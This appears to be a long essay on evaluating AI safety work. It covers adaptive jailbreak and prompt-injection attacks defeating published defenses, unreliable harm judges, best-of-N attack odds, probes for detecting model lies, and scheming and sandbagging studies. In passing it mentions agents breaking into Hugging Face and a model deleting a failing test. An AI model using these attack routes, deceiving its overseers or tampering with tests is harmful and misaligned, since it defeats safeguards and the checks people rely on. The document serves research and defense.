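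A successful attack is harder to define for language models than for image classifiers. A classifier's output can be checked against the correct label, but no formula separates harmful text from harmless text. Attacks on classifiers were also usually limited to small changes to the image, whereas a jailbreak can be any text, and some settings let the attacker retrain the model. It isn't even clear what should count as an attack, since someone can get a model to print a harmful sentence by asking it to repeat one.

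Attacks are harder to find for text than for images because text is made of discrete units. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't change a word by a similarly small amount, so gradients are much less useful for finding attacks. The best attacks often come from people trying ideas by hand. Developers therefore have no reliable way to generate the worst cases for adversarial training.

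Researchers usually have a second language model judge whether a model's answer is harmful. If a defense filters answers in much the same way as the judge, it can score almost perfectly while letting through harmful answers that the judge also fails to detect. A model that refuses every request also gets a perfect safety score. Many of the most important models are available only through a company's interface and change without notice, so a second team may not be testing the same model as the first.

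Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, tell much the same history but put more of the blame on the pursuit of scores. They think researchers focused on improving benchmark numbers and paid too little attention to rigorous testing. They want academics to study narrow questions on open models. For example, a researcher could test only whether an attack gets a model to use slurs, which is much easier to check than harm in general. Or a developer could train a model to reveal a key only when it receives a secret input, so that everyone knows a successful attack exists and can check whether a method finds it. Schwinn and colleagues also want public leaderboards with standard attacks.

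The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest, and Schwinn and colleagues call Rando and colleagues' paper complementary to their own. Both recommend working on narrow problems with clear criteria for success. Rando and colleagues add that a paper should state whether it is about real-world security or scientific understanding. Showing that a deployed product can do serious harm is worthwhile even if nobody can define harm exactly, but a claim to have advanced the science requires a problem defined precisely enough for the result to be checked.

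There are good objections to the narrow approach, including one that Schwinn and colleagues raise against themselves. They note that defenses tuned to tiny pixel changes failed against simple changes of color or weather, and that people jailbroke leading models with very simple rewordings that automatic attacks had missed. A leaderboard for slurs could repeat this failure. Rando and colleagues consider the opposite possibility, that researchers are struggling because they have finally left toy problems for real ones. That may be true, but it doesn't help anyone tell whether a defense works.

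The evidence suggests that the problem is poor benchmarks and careless claims about what they measure, more than benchmarks as such. Carlini himself helped build one, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), in which an AI agent gets a published image defense and its code and has to break the defense, exactly as a researcher in this field would. For comparison, it also includes tidy versions written as exercises. In the paper's final version, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the later Opus 4 break 75 and 79 percent of the exercises, but 13 and 30 percent of the real defenses. A benchmark made only of exercises would have hidden most of the difference between the two models.

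### Stronger tests of recent defenses

Schwinn and colleagues expected fewer outsiders to break published defenses in the future, because attacks on language models cost so much more. But eight months later, a team from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions reported breaking such defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The team tested twelve recent defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. When the team fitted its attacks to each defense, the success rate rose above 90 percent for most of them.

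Two of the twelve defenses, which add reminders or markings to the prompt, let through as few as 1 percent of a fixed set of attacks but over 95 percent of adaptive ones. A model that its developers had trained against known attacks went from letting through 2 percent to 96 percent. The most resistant of four separate detectors still failed 71 percent of the time. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, so the figures aren't the result of a judge counting failed attacks as successes. They still think detectors are worth having, because detectors stop unsophisticated attackers.

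They also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. On a subset of the scenarios, an automatic search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while at least one person succeeded every time. The comparison favors the human side because hundreds of people tried, but real products also face many attackers.

These results show that weak testing is common in work on language models, but not that former robustness researchers brought it with them. Fixed test sets are normal throughout machine learning, and an author who has never studied attacks may not know why they fail here, which would be a missing skill rather than a mismatched one. Better evidence of mismatch is that the field at first treated language models much like image classifiers. Because gradient attacks had beaten any human attacker on images, researchers tried to reproduce that success on language models, and then trusted these attacks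 to test defenses even though they were slow and unreliable there.

Results from 2026 are mostly similar. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reviews defenses that look for signs of an attack in a model's activations. It reports that attackers have repeatedly bypassed them, in one case with a 100 percent success rate after three changes to the attack used in the original evaluation. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds that every type of defense it covers still has weaknesses under adaptive testing. It recommends that testers decide in advance how persistent the attacker will be and check that the defended model is still useful.

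*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports an exception, a defense that controls an agent's actions from outside the model. Attacks succeeded 4.2 percent of the time before the testers adapted them and 2.6 percent afterward. With only three runs, the small fall is not meaningful, but the rate clearly did not jump to 90 percent. This result fits security specialists' advice to put firm limits in ordinary code. Safeguards around commercial models may also be stronger than academic defenses. Willison (2026) noted in June that Anthropic still reported no universal jailbreak (one that works across many kinds of request) for Claude Mythos, although someone had found what the company called a potential narrow one.

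### Judges that change the score

A jailbreak's success rate also depends on how success is judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight kinds of jailbreak on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests. They scored the answers in three ways: by searching for standard refusal phrases, with a trained classifier, and with a language model that rated how specific and convincing each answer was.

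| Type of jailbreak | No refusal phrase found | Trained classifier | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96% | 63% | 3% |
| Fictional framing | 66% | 0% | 37% |
| Persuasion | 62% | 7% | 53% |
| Average of all eight | 68% | 20% | 27% |

Translation is the best of the eight methods by the first two measures and the worst by the third. When Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the translation answers from one model, they found that 31 just translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping. The disagreement among the measures doesn't prove that the language-model judge is right, since nobody had labeled all the answers by hand.

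*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which comes partly from the same group as Schwinn's position paper, did collect human labels, for 6,642 answers that one automatic judge had called harmful. The human labelers agreed with the judge on only 1,437 of them, or 22 percent. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless answers the wrong way around.) Four other judges performed on average only slightly better than a coin flip. Results are especially misleading for attacks that generate thousands of answers and keep the one the judge rates most harmful, because this also selects the judge's mistakes. The paper's remedy is another benchmark, limited to requests that judges can assess more consistently. That should make comparisons more reliable, but it leaves out ambiguous cases that a real product still has to handle.

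### What a 2 percent success rate means

Anthropic's figure for Claude Opus 5, a 2 percent success rate within 15 attempts, shows how much the number of attempts matters. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker fails *K* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*, so

chance of at least one success in *K* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

For 15 attempts, the left side is 0.02, so (1 − *p*)^15 is 0.98. The fifteenth root of 0.98 is about 0.998654, so *p* is about 0.13 percent. The attacker has even odds of success once 0.998654^*K* falls to 0.5, which takes ln 0.5 / ln 0.998654, or about 515 attempts. At one attempt per minute, a program would make that many in less than nine hours.

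Independence means that the result of one attempt does not affect the next. A person who learns from each failure breaks this assumption and may need far fewer than 515 attempts. The formula also assumes that every target is equally easy. Suppose attacks always succeed in 2 out of 100 test scenarios and never in the other 98. The success rate after 15 attempts is again 2 percent, but it stays at 2 percent after 515 attempts or more.

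Anthropic's other figure, 0.2 percent for a single attempt, rules out that extreme case, in which the single-attempt rate would also have been 2 percent. But if every scenario had a 0.2 percent chance, 15 attempts would succeed about 3 percent of the time, not 2. Either some scenarios are harder than others or the published figures are too rounded to tell. Readers can make such checks when a developer reports success rates for several numbers of attempts.

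Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for unequal difficulty by giving each request its own chance of success. In their model, the share of requests for which all *N* attempts fail shrinks roughly in proportion to *N*^(−α), where α depends on the attack, the model and the judge. If α is 0.5 and half the requests have not succeeded after 100 attempts, a quarter will still not have succeeded after 400. If every request had the same chance of success, that share would be only about 6 percent. Using 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also found that an attack that was weaker on the first attempt could overtake a stronger one by the fifteenth, so ranking attacks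 by single attempts can give the wrong order for an attacker who keeps trying.

A system may be unsafe even if its attack success rate is low and accurately measured. If attackers send a million hidden instructions and each has a 0.13 percent chance of working, about 1,300 will succeed. Whether that is tolerable depends on what one success gives the attacker, which might be a false discount or help with a pathogen.

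The score also covers only the attack routes that someone tested. *False Floors* (2026) cites a test in which none of 140 handcrafted attacks through a web browser worked on two frontier models. In its own tests, attacks through skill files, which an agent loads for particular tasks, worked about half the time across five undefended models. The two tests differed too much for a fair comparison of the routes, but a company that had run only the browser test might have thought its agents were safe. None of these tests covers misalignment. A model that resists every attack in a benchmark could still delete a failing software test when nobody is attacking it.

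### Why the habit persists

Researchers have known most of this for years, but they have strong incentives to ignore it. Carlini's 2020 post describes an author who has spent six months on a defense. If the author tries hard to break it and succeeds, they have nothing left to publish, since conferences seldom accept negative results. Carlini doesn't accuse anyone of cheating. A serious attack takes time, nobody requires it, and the author is better off if it fails.

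Reviewers don't reliably catch the problem. Each of the main conferences was receiving between 50 and 100 defenses at the time, more than the few specialists in attacks could review, so some weak papers got through by luck. According to Carlini, reviewers were also less likely to accept a defense that worked well against a limited kind of attacker than one that was claimed to protect against everything, though the broader claims were usually wrong.

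Fixed tests also take little effort to run, and their results are easy to compare. Tomas can run his 500 saved jailbreaks with 500 queries. One widely used automatic attack takes 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 in all, to produce a single short string of text, and an attack designed for one defense also takes an expert's time. A reviewer can compare Tomas's 1 percent with a rival's 3 percent, but comparing two defenses is much harder when different people have spent different numbers of weeks trying to break them.

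Even defenses for images are hard to check independently. When Carlini and colleagues looked for defenses to include in their benchmark, they found 211 suitable papers with public code, but could get the code working for only 46. They mainly blame outdated software and missing instructions, not errors in the research. Still, if an author's code no longer runs, other researchers are unlikely to re-examine the work and expose any flaws.

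### What robustness researchers brought to safety work

The people who exposed these failures were mostly robustness researchers themselves, and their most useful contribution to AI safety is the practice of having someone try hard to break a result. In most fields, a paper can stand for years before anyone repeats the experiment. Later attacks defeated more than thirty image defenses by some published counts and more than fifty by others, depending on which studies are included. Before submitting their paper, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the teams behind all thirteen defenses and offered to share their code or altered images. All but one team replied, and every team that replied accepted that the attacks worked.

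They also brought a rule that cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century, which is to assume the attacker knows how the defense works. A safeguard that fails once its design leaks is a poor basis for releasing a dangerous model. Guidelines such as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommend starting with the reason for a test, such as a real attacker who could do a particular kind of harm. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities start with a similar threat model, and Tomas would have chosen a different measure if he had done the same.

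In *A crisis in adversarial machine learning* (2022), Carlini complained that undergraduates were still breaking published defenses, but he thought the field had become very good at evaluation when people tried hard. Software can now do some of that evaluation. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. By 2025, a combination of AI agents could break 37 percent of the real defenses in *AutoAdvExBench*. Such agents should make it easier for researchers to test their own defenses.

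Carlini argues that attacks are informative even for people who worry more about accidents than attackers, because if someone trying to make a model deceive its user cannot do it, the model is unlikely to start doing so by chance. The argument is weaker if the attacker searched poorly, and Carlini admits that searching well is difficult. Asked whether text might be easier to defend than images, he said that it might, but that he could judge an image defense in two days and knew of nobody who could do the same for a language model. A misaligned model could also behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested, which an image classifier never does.

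Tomas's employer could make better use of him by changing his assignment. It could ask him to get the dangerous help himself, instead of asking for a lower success rate on known jailbreaks. He would have full details of the safeguards and several weeks to work, the same amount of time as the person in the threat model. A biologist would then judge whether what he obtained was useful.

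## Philosophers and the problem of access to model internals

Researchers can find out whether a model gives dangerous help by reading what it writes. That text is weaker evidence of whether the model believes what it says or intends to deceive. Philosophers have studied belief and deception for centuries, and AI companies now hire them to help with such questions. But philosophers often settle questions by argument, and even a careful argument about a model's beliefs may rest on the wrong evidence if nobody has examined its internals.

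### One answer with several possible causes

Suppose a manufacturer recalls a kettle that can catch fire, and a shop's two chatbots both tell customers that the kettle is safe. One is mistaken because the shop trained it on a product list that left out the recall. The other learned about the recall, but the shop then rewarded it for answers that led to a sale, so it may be lying.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute point out in *Did you lie?* that a model trained to say that the sky is green might be lying, might have come to believe it, or might produce the sentence as a reflex. Similarly, the sales training may have overwritten what the chatbot knew about the recall, or taught it to answer every question about kettles with reassurance.

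The shop asks Ines, a philosopher, whether its sales chatbot is lying. She can't tell from one answer, because a chatbot that was merely misinformed could give the same one. More answers help only if the two chatbots' answers start to differ. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) borrow W. V. Quine's image of bushes trimmed into identical elephants, although the branches inside grow differently. If the sales chatbot tells the same story however Ines asks, she can't tell from its answers whether it is lying or misinformed.

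### What each level of access lets a philosopher test

Ines has only a chat window, but she can still run experiments by changing the situation. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may understand that it is misleading its owner, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it whines just as much when the owner is obviously skeptical, it has more likely learned a reflex. Ines could tell the sales chatbot that a customer has already read the recall notice. If the chatbot adjusts its story to what the customer knows, it is probably doing more than repeating a trained phrase.

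Some interfaces also show output probabilities, which are how likely the model was to choose each possible next word. Ines can use these to distinguish a chatbot that nearly answered "no" from one that was almost certain to answer "yes." *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) describes a detector that uses a model's answers to unrelated follow-up questions. When the researchers replaced a truthful model's correct answers with wrong ones by hand, the detector still rated the model unlikely to be lying. The detector was therefore responding to more than false statements, as Ines needs it to if she is to distinguish a liar from a misinformed chatbot.

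When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run the model and record its activations. Ines could train a probe on the activations to test for the recall, then alter them and see whether the chatbot's answer changes.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much each kind of access helps detect lies. They trained detectors for four open models on transcripts already labeled as honest or lying, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 3,000 transcripts but no activations, the average score was 0.90. With activations from a single layer (one stage of the model's calculation), just 100 transcripts gave 0.92, and 3,000 gave 0.98. Using more layers added almost nothing.

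All these scores are for one kind of lie, in which the model had instructions to deceive. On kinds of lie absent from the detectors' training data, the average score with full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind, adding activations made the detectors worse. Activations are therefore most useful for catching lies similar to the examples a researcher already has.

The closest form of access includes a laboratory's unreleased models and training records. Ines might learn more from a record of which answers the shop rewarded than from any probe. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only send it questions did not. Because the first team had both the weights and the data, the exercise doesn't show which made the difference.

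### Permission, skill and collaborators

People who say that philosophers lack access may mean that companies won't let them examine models, that they can't do the technical work, or that they have nobody to do it with. Open models have removed much of the first obstacle. Cooney and colleagues tested lie detectors on 31 open models with between 2 billion and a trillion weights. But the strongest commercial models remain closed, as do most records of how companies trained them.

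Outside experts of every kind face limits on access. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers carried out the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach over six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers could examine only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

Lack of technical skill is an obstacle for philosophers, on top of the usual difficulty of changing field, but some have overcome it. In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a short online version of their paper, Levinstein and Herrmann call themselves philosophers, "not ML people," but they trained and tested probes on a model with 33 billion weights. Berger (2026), working alone at a philosophy institute at Ruhr University Bochum, did similar work on three smaller models in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector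 Approach to LLM Deception*.

Collaborators helped too. In the journal version of *Still no lie detector for language models* (2025), Levinstein and Herrmann thank the Center for AI Safety for the use of its computers. They also thank the two researchers whose method they had criticized, who shared their code and data. Levinstein and Herrmann both had grants as well. These examples are all successes, because philosophers who gave up on a first probe don't publish papers about it. Still, they suggest that for basic questions about belief, a philosopher needs a technically skilled colleague more than a company's permission.

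### Two philosophers test a lie detector

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to classify statements as true or false from a model's activations. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann began by training similar probes on Meta's LLaMA 30b, using thousands of labeled statements such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya." They tested each probe on a subject that was not in its training data. The probes were right 69 to 97 percent of the time, depending on the subject and the layer, which seemed to show that the model's activations contained a general record of what is true.

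They then tried negated sentences. A probe that detects truth should classify "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" about as accurately as the original sentence. On scientific facts, accuracy fell from about 82 percent to between 37 and 41 percent, worse than a coin flip. A probe unaffected by the negation would have scored about 18 percent, so these probes tracked neither the truth of the negated sentence nor that of the original. When the training data also included the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60 percent.

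The other method they tested, by Collin Burns and colleagues, needs no labels. Researchers give a probe pairs of sentences, each consisting of a statement and its negation, and train it to produce numbers that behave like probabilities. If *p* is the number for the statement and *q* the number for its negation, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

(1 − *p* − *q*)² + min(*p*, *q*)²

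The left part of the formula is small when the two numbers add up to 1, and the right part is small when either number is near 0. A probe that answers 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.25, while one that answers 0.97 and 0.03 scores 0.0009. The formula doesn't depend on which sentence is true, and the probes separated sentences by negation instead. In the model's last layer, they gave sentences without a negation 0.97 on average and sentences with one 0.035. They were right about which sentences were true only 50 to 57 percent of the time.

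Better data might remove that shortcut, but Levinstein and Herrmann expect others. People can label only statements they are sure of, and these tend to be widely believed and easy to look up. A probe may therefore detect "true and widely believed" instead of "true." Checking that the probabilities add up to 1 does not help, because the probability that a statement is "true and widely believed" and the probability that it isn't would also add up to 1. The difference matters most for safety when a model has information that people lack.

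Even an accurate probe might not reveal a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts stock prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and then predicting the opposite. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle, but they are not the uncle's beliefs, because he buys stocks according to his own predictions. So before attributing a belief to the sales chatbot, Ines would have to show that it uses its information about the recall, for example to steer customers away from questions about fires.

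The paper also rejects an argument that language models cannot have beliefs because they only predict the next word. The linguist Emily Bender and colleagues made one version of this argument, and the computer scientist Murray Shanahan made another. In their follow-up paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein reply that the goal of a process doesn't determine how its products work. Evolution favors reproduction, but it produced people who track the truth about many things. In this case, people from other fields tried to settle from principle what a model can contain, and two philosophers answered that the question was largely empirical, which is the reverse of the mismatch one might expect.

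### Later tests of lie detectors

Other researchers soon asked whether models use what probes find. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark altered activations along the direction their probe had identified. The models then treated false statements as true and true ones as false. Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four criteria for a belief-like state: it should be accurate, coherent (so that a statement and its negation don't both count as true), uniform across topics, and used by the model in producing its output. They treat all four as matters of degree.

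Many probes still track something other than truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) examined eight earlier probes on models playing characters such as a flat-earther. They also designed three tests that separate truth from something that usually accompanies it, and each of the eight probes failed at least one. In one test, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The answer "(13)" is correct but disobeys the instruction, while "[11]" is wrong but obeys it, so a probe that tracks obedience instead of honesty scores the wrong answer higher. The researchers then built a probe that passes all three tests. This is progress, but they designed both the probe and the tests, so the probe may fail on a distinction they did not think of.

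Researchers also struggle to find models they can be certain are lying. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to act on a hidden belief and deny it, and kept only cases where the model's written reasoning revealed the belief. Three detectors had been right 81 to 85 percent of the time on models that were only instructed to lie, counting lies and honest answers equally, but they were right only 50 to 65 percent of the time on the trained liars, where guessing would give 50. A language model that read the written reasoning was right 82 percent of the time, partly because the researchers had selected cases where the reasoning revealed the lie.

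Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that testing a lie detector is circular, since it requires knowing what the model believes, which takes some form of lie detection. Smith and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, cite the two philosophers' work and consider the lack of trustworthy examples the main bottleneck in research on detecting deception. Access to activations doesn't provide such examples, so the problem would remain even if every laboratory opened its models.

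### What philosophy adds to interpretability

Williams and colleagues, most of whom work in a philosophy department in Copenhagen, argue that philosophers can help with three open problems in interpretability. One is how to divide a network into parts that people can understand. Philosophers of science have long observed that biologists explain the same animal through its organs, its cells or its molecules. The paper therefore recommends choosing a division to suit the purpose, rather than looking for a single correct one, as researchers often do. The best division for detecting deception may not be the best for controlling what a model writes.

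Another problem is that researchers use the word "feature" in two senses. Some mean a pattern of activity inside a model, while others mean the thing in the world that the pattern stands for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the pattern a vehicle and what it stands for its content. This distinction lets Ines ask separately whether the sales chatbot represents the recall and which activations do so.

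The remaining problem is how to detect deception from a model's internals, which requires a definition of deception. On the standard view, a liar says something false without believing it, whereas a deceiver intentionally causes a false belief and need not say anything false. Berger's example is a Mr. Bronston, who was asked in court whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He truthfully answered that his company had once had one, which concealed his own accounts.

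Berger used the philosophical distinction between lying and misleading to test whether lie detectors miss answers like Bronston's. For each of 97 questions, the test included an honest answer, a lie and an answer that misleads without being false. Probes trained to recognize false statements flagged 79 to 84 percent of the lies, but only 47 to 57 percent of the misleading answers. Probes trained and tested on short conversations instead of isolated sentences flagged 64 to 82 percent of the misleading answers.

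Ethics also matters, because some concealment is desirable. Williams and colleagues imagine finding one mechanism that hides dangerous abilities from regulators, a second that withholds public figures' home addresses, and a third that makes the model send a user with chest pain to emergency care instead of offering a diagnosis. A detector might flag all three, but developers should remove only the first.

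Interpretability researchers might reply that they can do this philosophy themselves. Williams and colleagues answer that philosophers know the relevant literature, and that not doing technical work helps them take a broader view. The first reason is better than the second, since Levinstein and Herrmann, whose work is one of the paper's main examples, are persuasive largely because they did the technical work.

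### A log of a model's thoughts

Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers need to know more than which concepts are active inside a model. The concepts "kill" and "humans" are active whether a system represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans." Researchers also need to know the system's attitude to what it represents. A system that represents a war might believe that one has begun, or might have one as its goal. Philosophers call states such as beliefs and goals propositional attitudes because they are attitudes toward propositions, which can be true or false.

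Chalmers proposes a long-term project called thought logging, in which a second system reads an AI's internal state and lists the AI's most important attitudes over time. In his example, a chess-playing system's log records the goal of winning, a judgment with 80 percent confidence that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and finally the move. Ines would look for a log with a belief that the kettle was recalled and a goal that customers should think otherwise.

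Such a log would need evidence that an internal state carries information and that the system uses it. A state carries information about something if it reliably occurs when that thing is present, and the system uses the state if it affects later processing and behavior. Researchers have found both kinds of evidence in a network that plays Othello. They used probes to identify the pattern of activity that represented a black tile on a particular square. When they changed it to the pattern for a white tile, the network made moves consistent with a white tile there.

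Real language models are harder to interpret. Researchers edited one so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome and even advised people to fly there to see it. But when given the start of a sentence about a tower in Rome, the model did not complete it with "Eiffel Tower," so the edit had changed something narrower than a belief. Most probes also look for one proposition that the researcher chose in advance, so they would miss a goal nobody thought of. Chalmers expects the project to take decades.

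Long before language models existed, philosophers disagreed about what evidence an interpreter needs to work out a person's beliefs and desires. In the 1970s, Donald Davidson tried to do it from behavior alone, whereas David Lewis allowed himself every physical fact about the person. Nobody has all those facts about a human brain, but researchers can have nearly all the computational facts about an open model, so they can attempt Lewis's thought experiment in practice.

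### Lessons from research on apes

Researchers can also misread behavior that they observe clearly. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe seemed to invent a phrase when she signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, but nobody had worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance. Herbert Terrace later recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim, whose most famous "sentence" was 16 signs long and mostly repeated that he wanted an orange. Terrace found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim.

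Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, find similar weaknesses in studies of scheming. In a study of sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, researchers instructed models to answer some questions wrongly, and the models did, as any model that follows instructions would. Other studies present a model with an alarming story and two conflicting instructions, such as to finish its work at all costs and to shut itself down. Summerfield's team suggests repeating the test with a choice between two desserts. If the model wavers just as much about dessert, its wavering about shutdown is poor evidence that it wants to survive.

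They also object to the claim that models "know" when they are being tested. That claim rested partly on models' ability to pick out transcripts of tests, but a program can sort indoor from outdoor photographs without detecting whether its own computer is indoors. Anthropic's later probe for test awareness, which examined Claude Mythos Preview's activations while the model itself was being tested, is closer to the evidence needed to answer this objection.

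None of these criticisms required access to model internals. They relied on standards that psychologists had developed after making mistakes in animal research, and here the imported expertise exposed real mistakes in the new field. But models may scheme even if a study fails to prove it, and the criticism of contrived stories is weaker now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face without being told to.

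### When behavior is enough

Some questions can be answered without access to a model's internals. Ines doesn't need it to decide what would count as deception, and a shop that only wants its chatbots to stop recommending dangerous kettles can count the false answers and correct both models. Smith and colleagues make the same point about flattery, which developers can measure and reduce without knowing whether a model intends it.

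Outputs can also reveal something like a belief. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) checks whether a model's answers to related questions are consistent before counting a contradictory statement as a lie, and larger models pass this check more often. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, inferred a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and found that it helps predict how highly capable models will answer new prompts. One of the models that Cooney and colleagues trained denied knowing whether its user was male or female, but it revealed a hidden belief by using feminine forms when it translated the user's sentence about a trip to a bakery into French.

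Herrmann and Levinstein recommended looking inside models partly because behavior offered little evidence in 2024, when language models mostly produced short texts and did no long-term planning. That reason is weaker now that agents carry out long tasks, because their choices provide the kind of evidence people use to infer one another's beliefs and goals.

The case for examining internals is strongest when a model might be trying to mislead its examiners, since a capable enough deceiver could behave like an honest model in every test. Berger adds that training against visible deception may reward deception that nobody notices, which would make behavioral tests less reliable over time. For now, though, behavioral methods are hard to beat. Anthropic found that simply asking a model whether its own statements were truthful scored 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing, and that its best method, asking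 a model with extra training in honesty, scored 0.88.

### Philosophers inside the laboratories

Philosophers who want to study closed models can now look for jobs with the developers. Google DeepMind and Anthropic each employ at least six philosophers, according to a New York Times article summarized in Rzeczpospolita's *Firmy AI zatrudniają filozofów. Chcą, by zadawali maszynom najtrudniejsze pytania*. In the same article, David Chalmers says that demand for philosophers trained in AI probably exceeds supply, which fits the finding that lack of skill is a bigger obstacle than lack of permission.

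The best-known of these jobs have little to do with activations. Observer's *The Philosophers Shaping Today's Most Powerful A.I. at Top Firms* (2026) reports that Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith work on the character of Anthropic's Claude. At Google DeepMind, Iason Gabriel leads work on AI and morality, and Henry Shevlin joined to study machine consciousness and people's relationships with AI. Training in ethics and the philosophy of mind suits this work, which is mainly about how a model should behave and how people should treat it. Philosophers at these companies also have colleagues nearby who can run a probe.

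Some critics suspect the companies of hiring philosophers to look responsible, which The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* calls "ethics-washing." Sam Altman has claimed that OpenAI employed hundreds of moral philosophers when it designed ChatGPT's rules, but that number doesn't show how much influence they had. Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher at the University of Sydney, told Observer that the companies are hiring people who "probe the issues," not publicists. He knows the field well but is not neutral, since Shevlin was once his doctoral student.

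Outsiders have fewer options, since even OpenAI's safety fellowship gives no access to internal systems. Goyal and colleagues found that the layer closest to the output provided nearly all the benefit of using activations to detect lies, so a company could share the activations from that layer and keep the weights to itself. It would have to check its own model first, because deeper layers continued to add useful information in Mistral, one of the four models studied.

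## Calculating how much mismatch adds to ramp-up time

A security tester who closes cases, a robustness researcher who lowers a score and a philosopher who argues from a model's answers can each lose months before anyone notices the mismatch. A short calculation shows how much time a whole team can lose this way. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from any employer's records.

### The formula

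Let *L* be ordinary learning time, the months any newcomer needs to learn the subfield's tools and literature, and let *m* be the share of new hires who are mismatched. Each mismatched hire also needs correction time, *X*, which is the sum of the discovery delay *D* and the relearning time *R*:

*X* = *D* + *R*

Well-matched hires become useful after *L* months and mismatched hires after *L* + *X*. The average over both groups is (1 − *m*)*L* + *m*(*L* + *X*), which simplifies to

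average ramp-up time = *L* + *mX*

For Ruth alone, *L* was one month, *D* three and *R* one, which gives her five months.

Suppose that ordinary learning takes four months. That is not especially long, since *A Case Study of Onboarding in Software Teams* (2021) notes that onboarding can take over six months even for developers who move within a company. Suppose also that 40 percent of hires are mismatched, that discovering the mismatch takes five months and that relearning takes three. Correcting a mismatch then takes eight months, and average ramp-up time is 4 + 0.4 × 8 = 7.2 months instead of 4. Because 60 percent of hires take 4 months and 40 percent take 12, an employer who plans on the average will be wrong about every hire.

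### Thirty hires over six months

An institute hires five people at the start of each month from month 0 to month 5. In each group, three are well matched and two are mismatched.

| Month | Employees | Useful, without mismatch | Useful, with mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 25 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 30 | 15 | 9 |
| 9 | 30 | 30 | 18 |
| 12 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| 15 | 30 | 30 | 26 |
| 17 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

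The institute has filled every post by month 5, but at month 6 only 9 of its 30 employees are doing useful work. That number rises to 18 at month 9 and stays there until month 12, when the first mismatched hires finish relearning. All 30 are doing useful work at month 17, eight months later than they would have been without mismatch.

The 12 mismatched people lose 8 months each, or 96 researcher-months in total. Without mismatch, the 30 hires would have done 315 months of useful work by month 17, so the institute loses about 30 percent of that.

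### What shortens ramp-up time

| Change | Average ramp-up (months) | Researcher-months lost to mismatch | Full capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 | 96 | Month 17 |
| Halve relearning time | 6.6 | 78 | Month 15.5 |
| Halve discovery delay | 6.2 | 66 | Month 14.5 |
| Halve the mismatched share | 5.6 | 48 | Month 17 |
| Double the hiring rate | 7.2 | 96 | Month 14 |

Halving the mismatched share always lowers the average most, because it halves all of *mX*, whereas halving the discovery delay shortens only part of *X*. But full capacity comes no sooner, since any remaining mismatched hire still needs 12 months. The employer also has to recognize mismatches during recruitment, when there is no work in the new subfield to judge, but can shorten the discovery delay after people have started.

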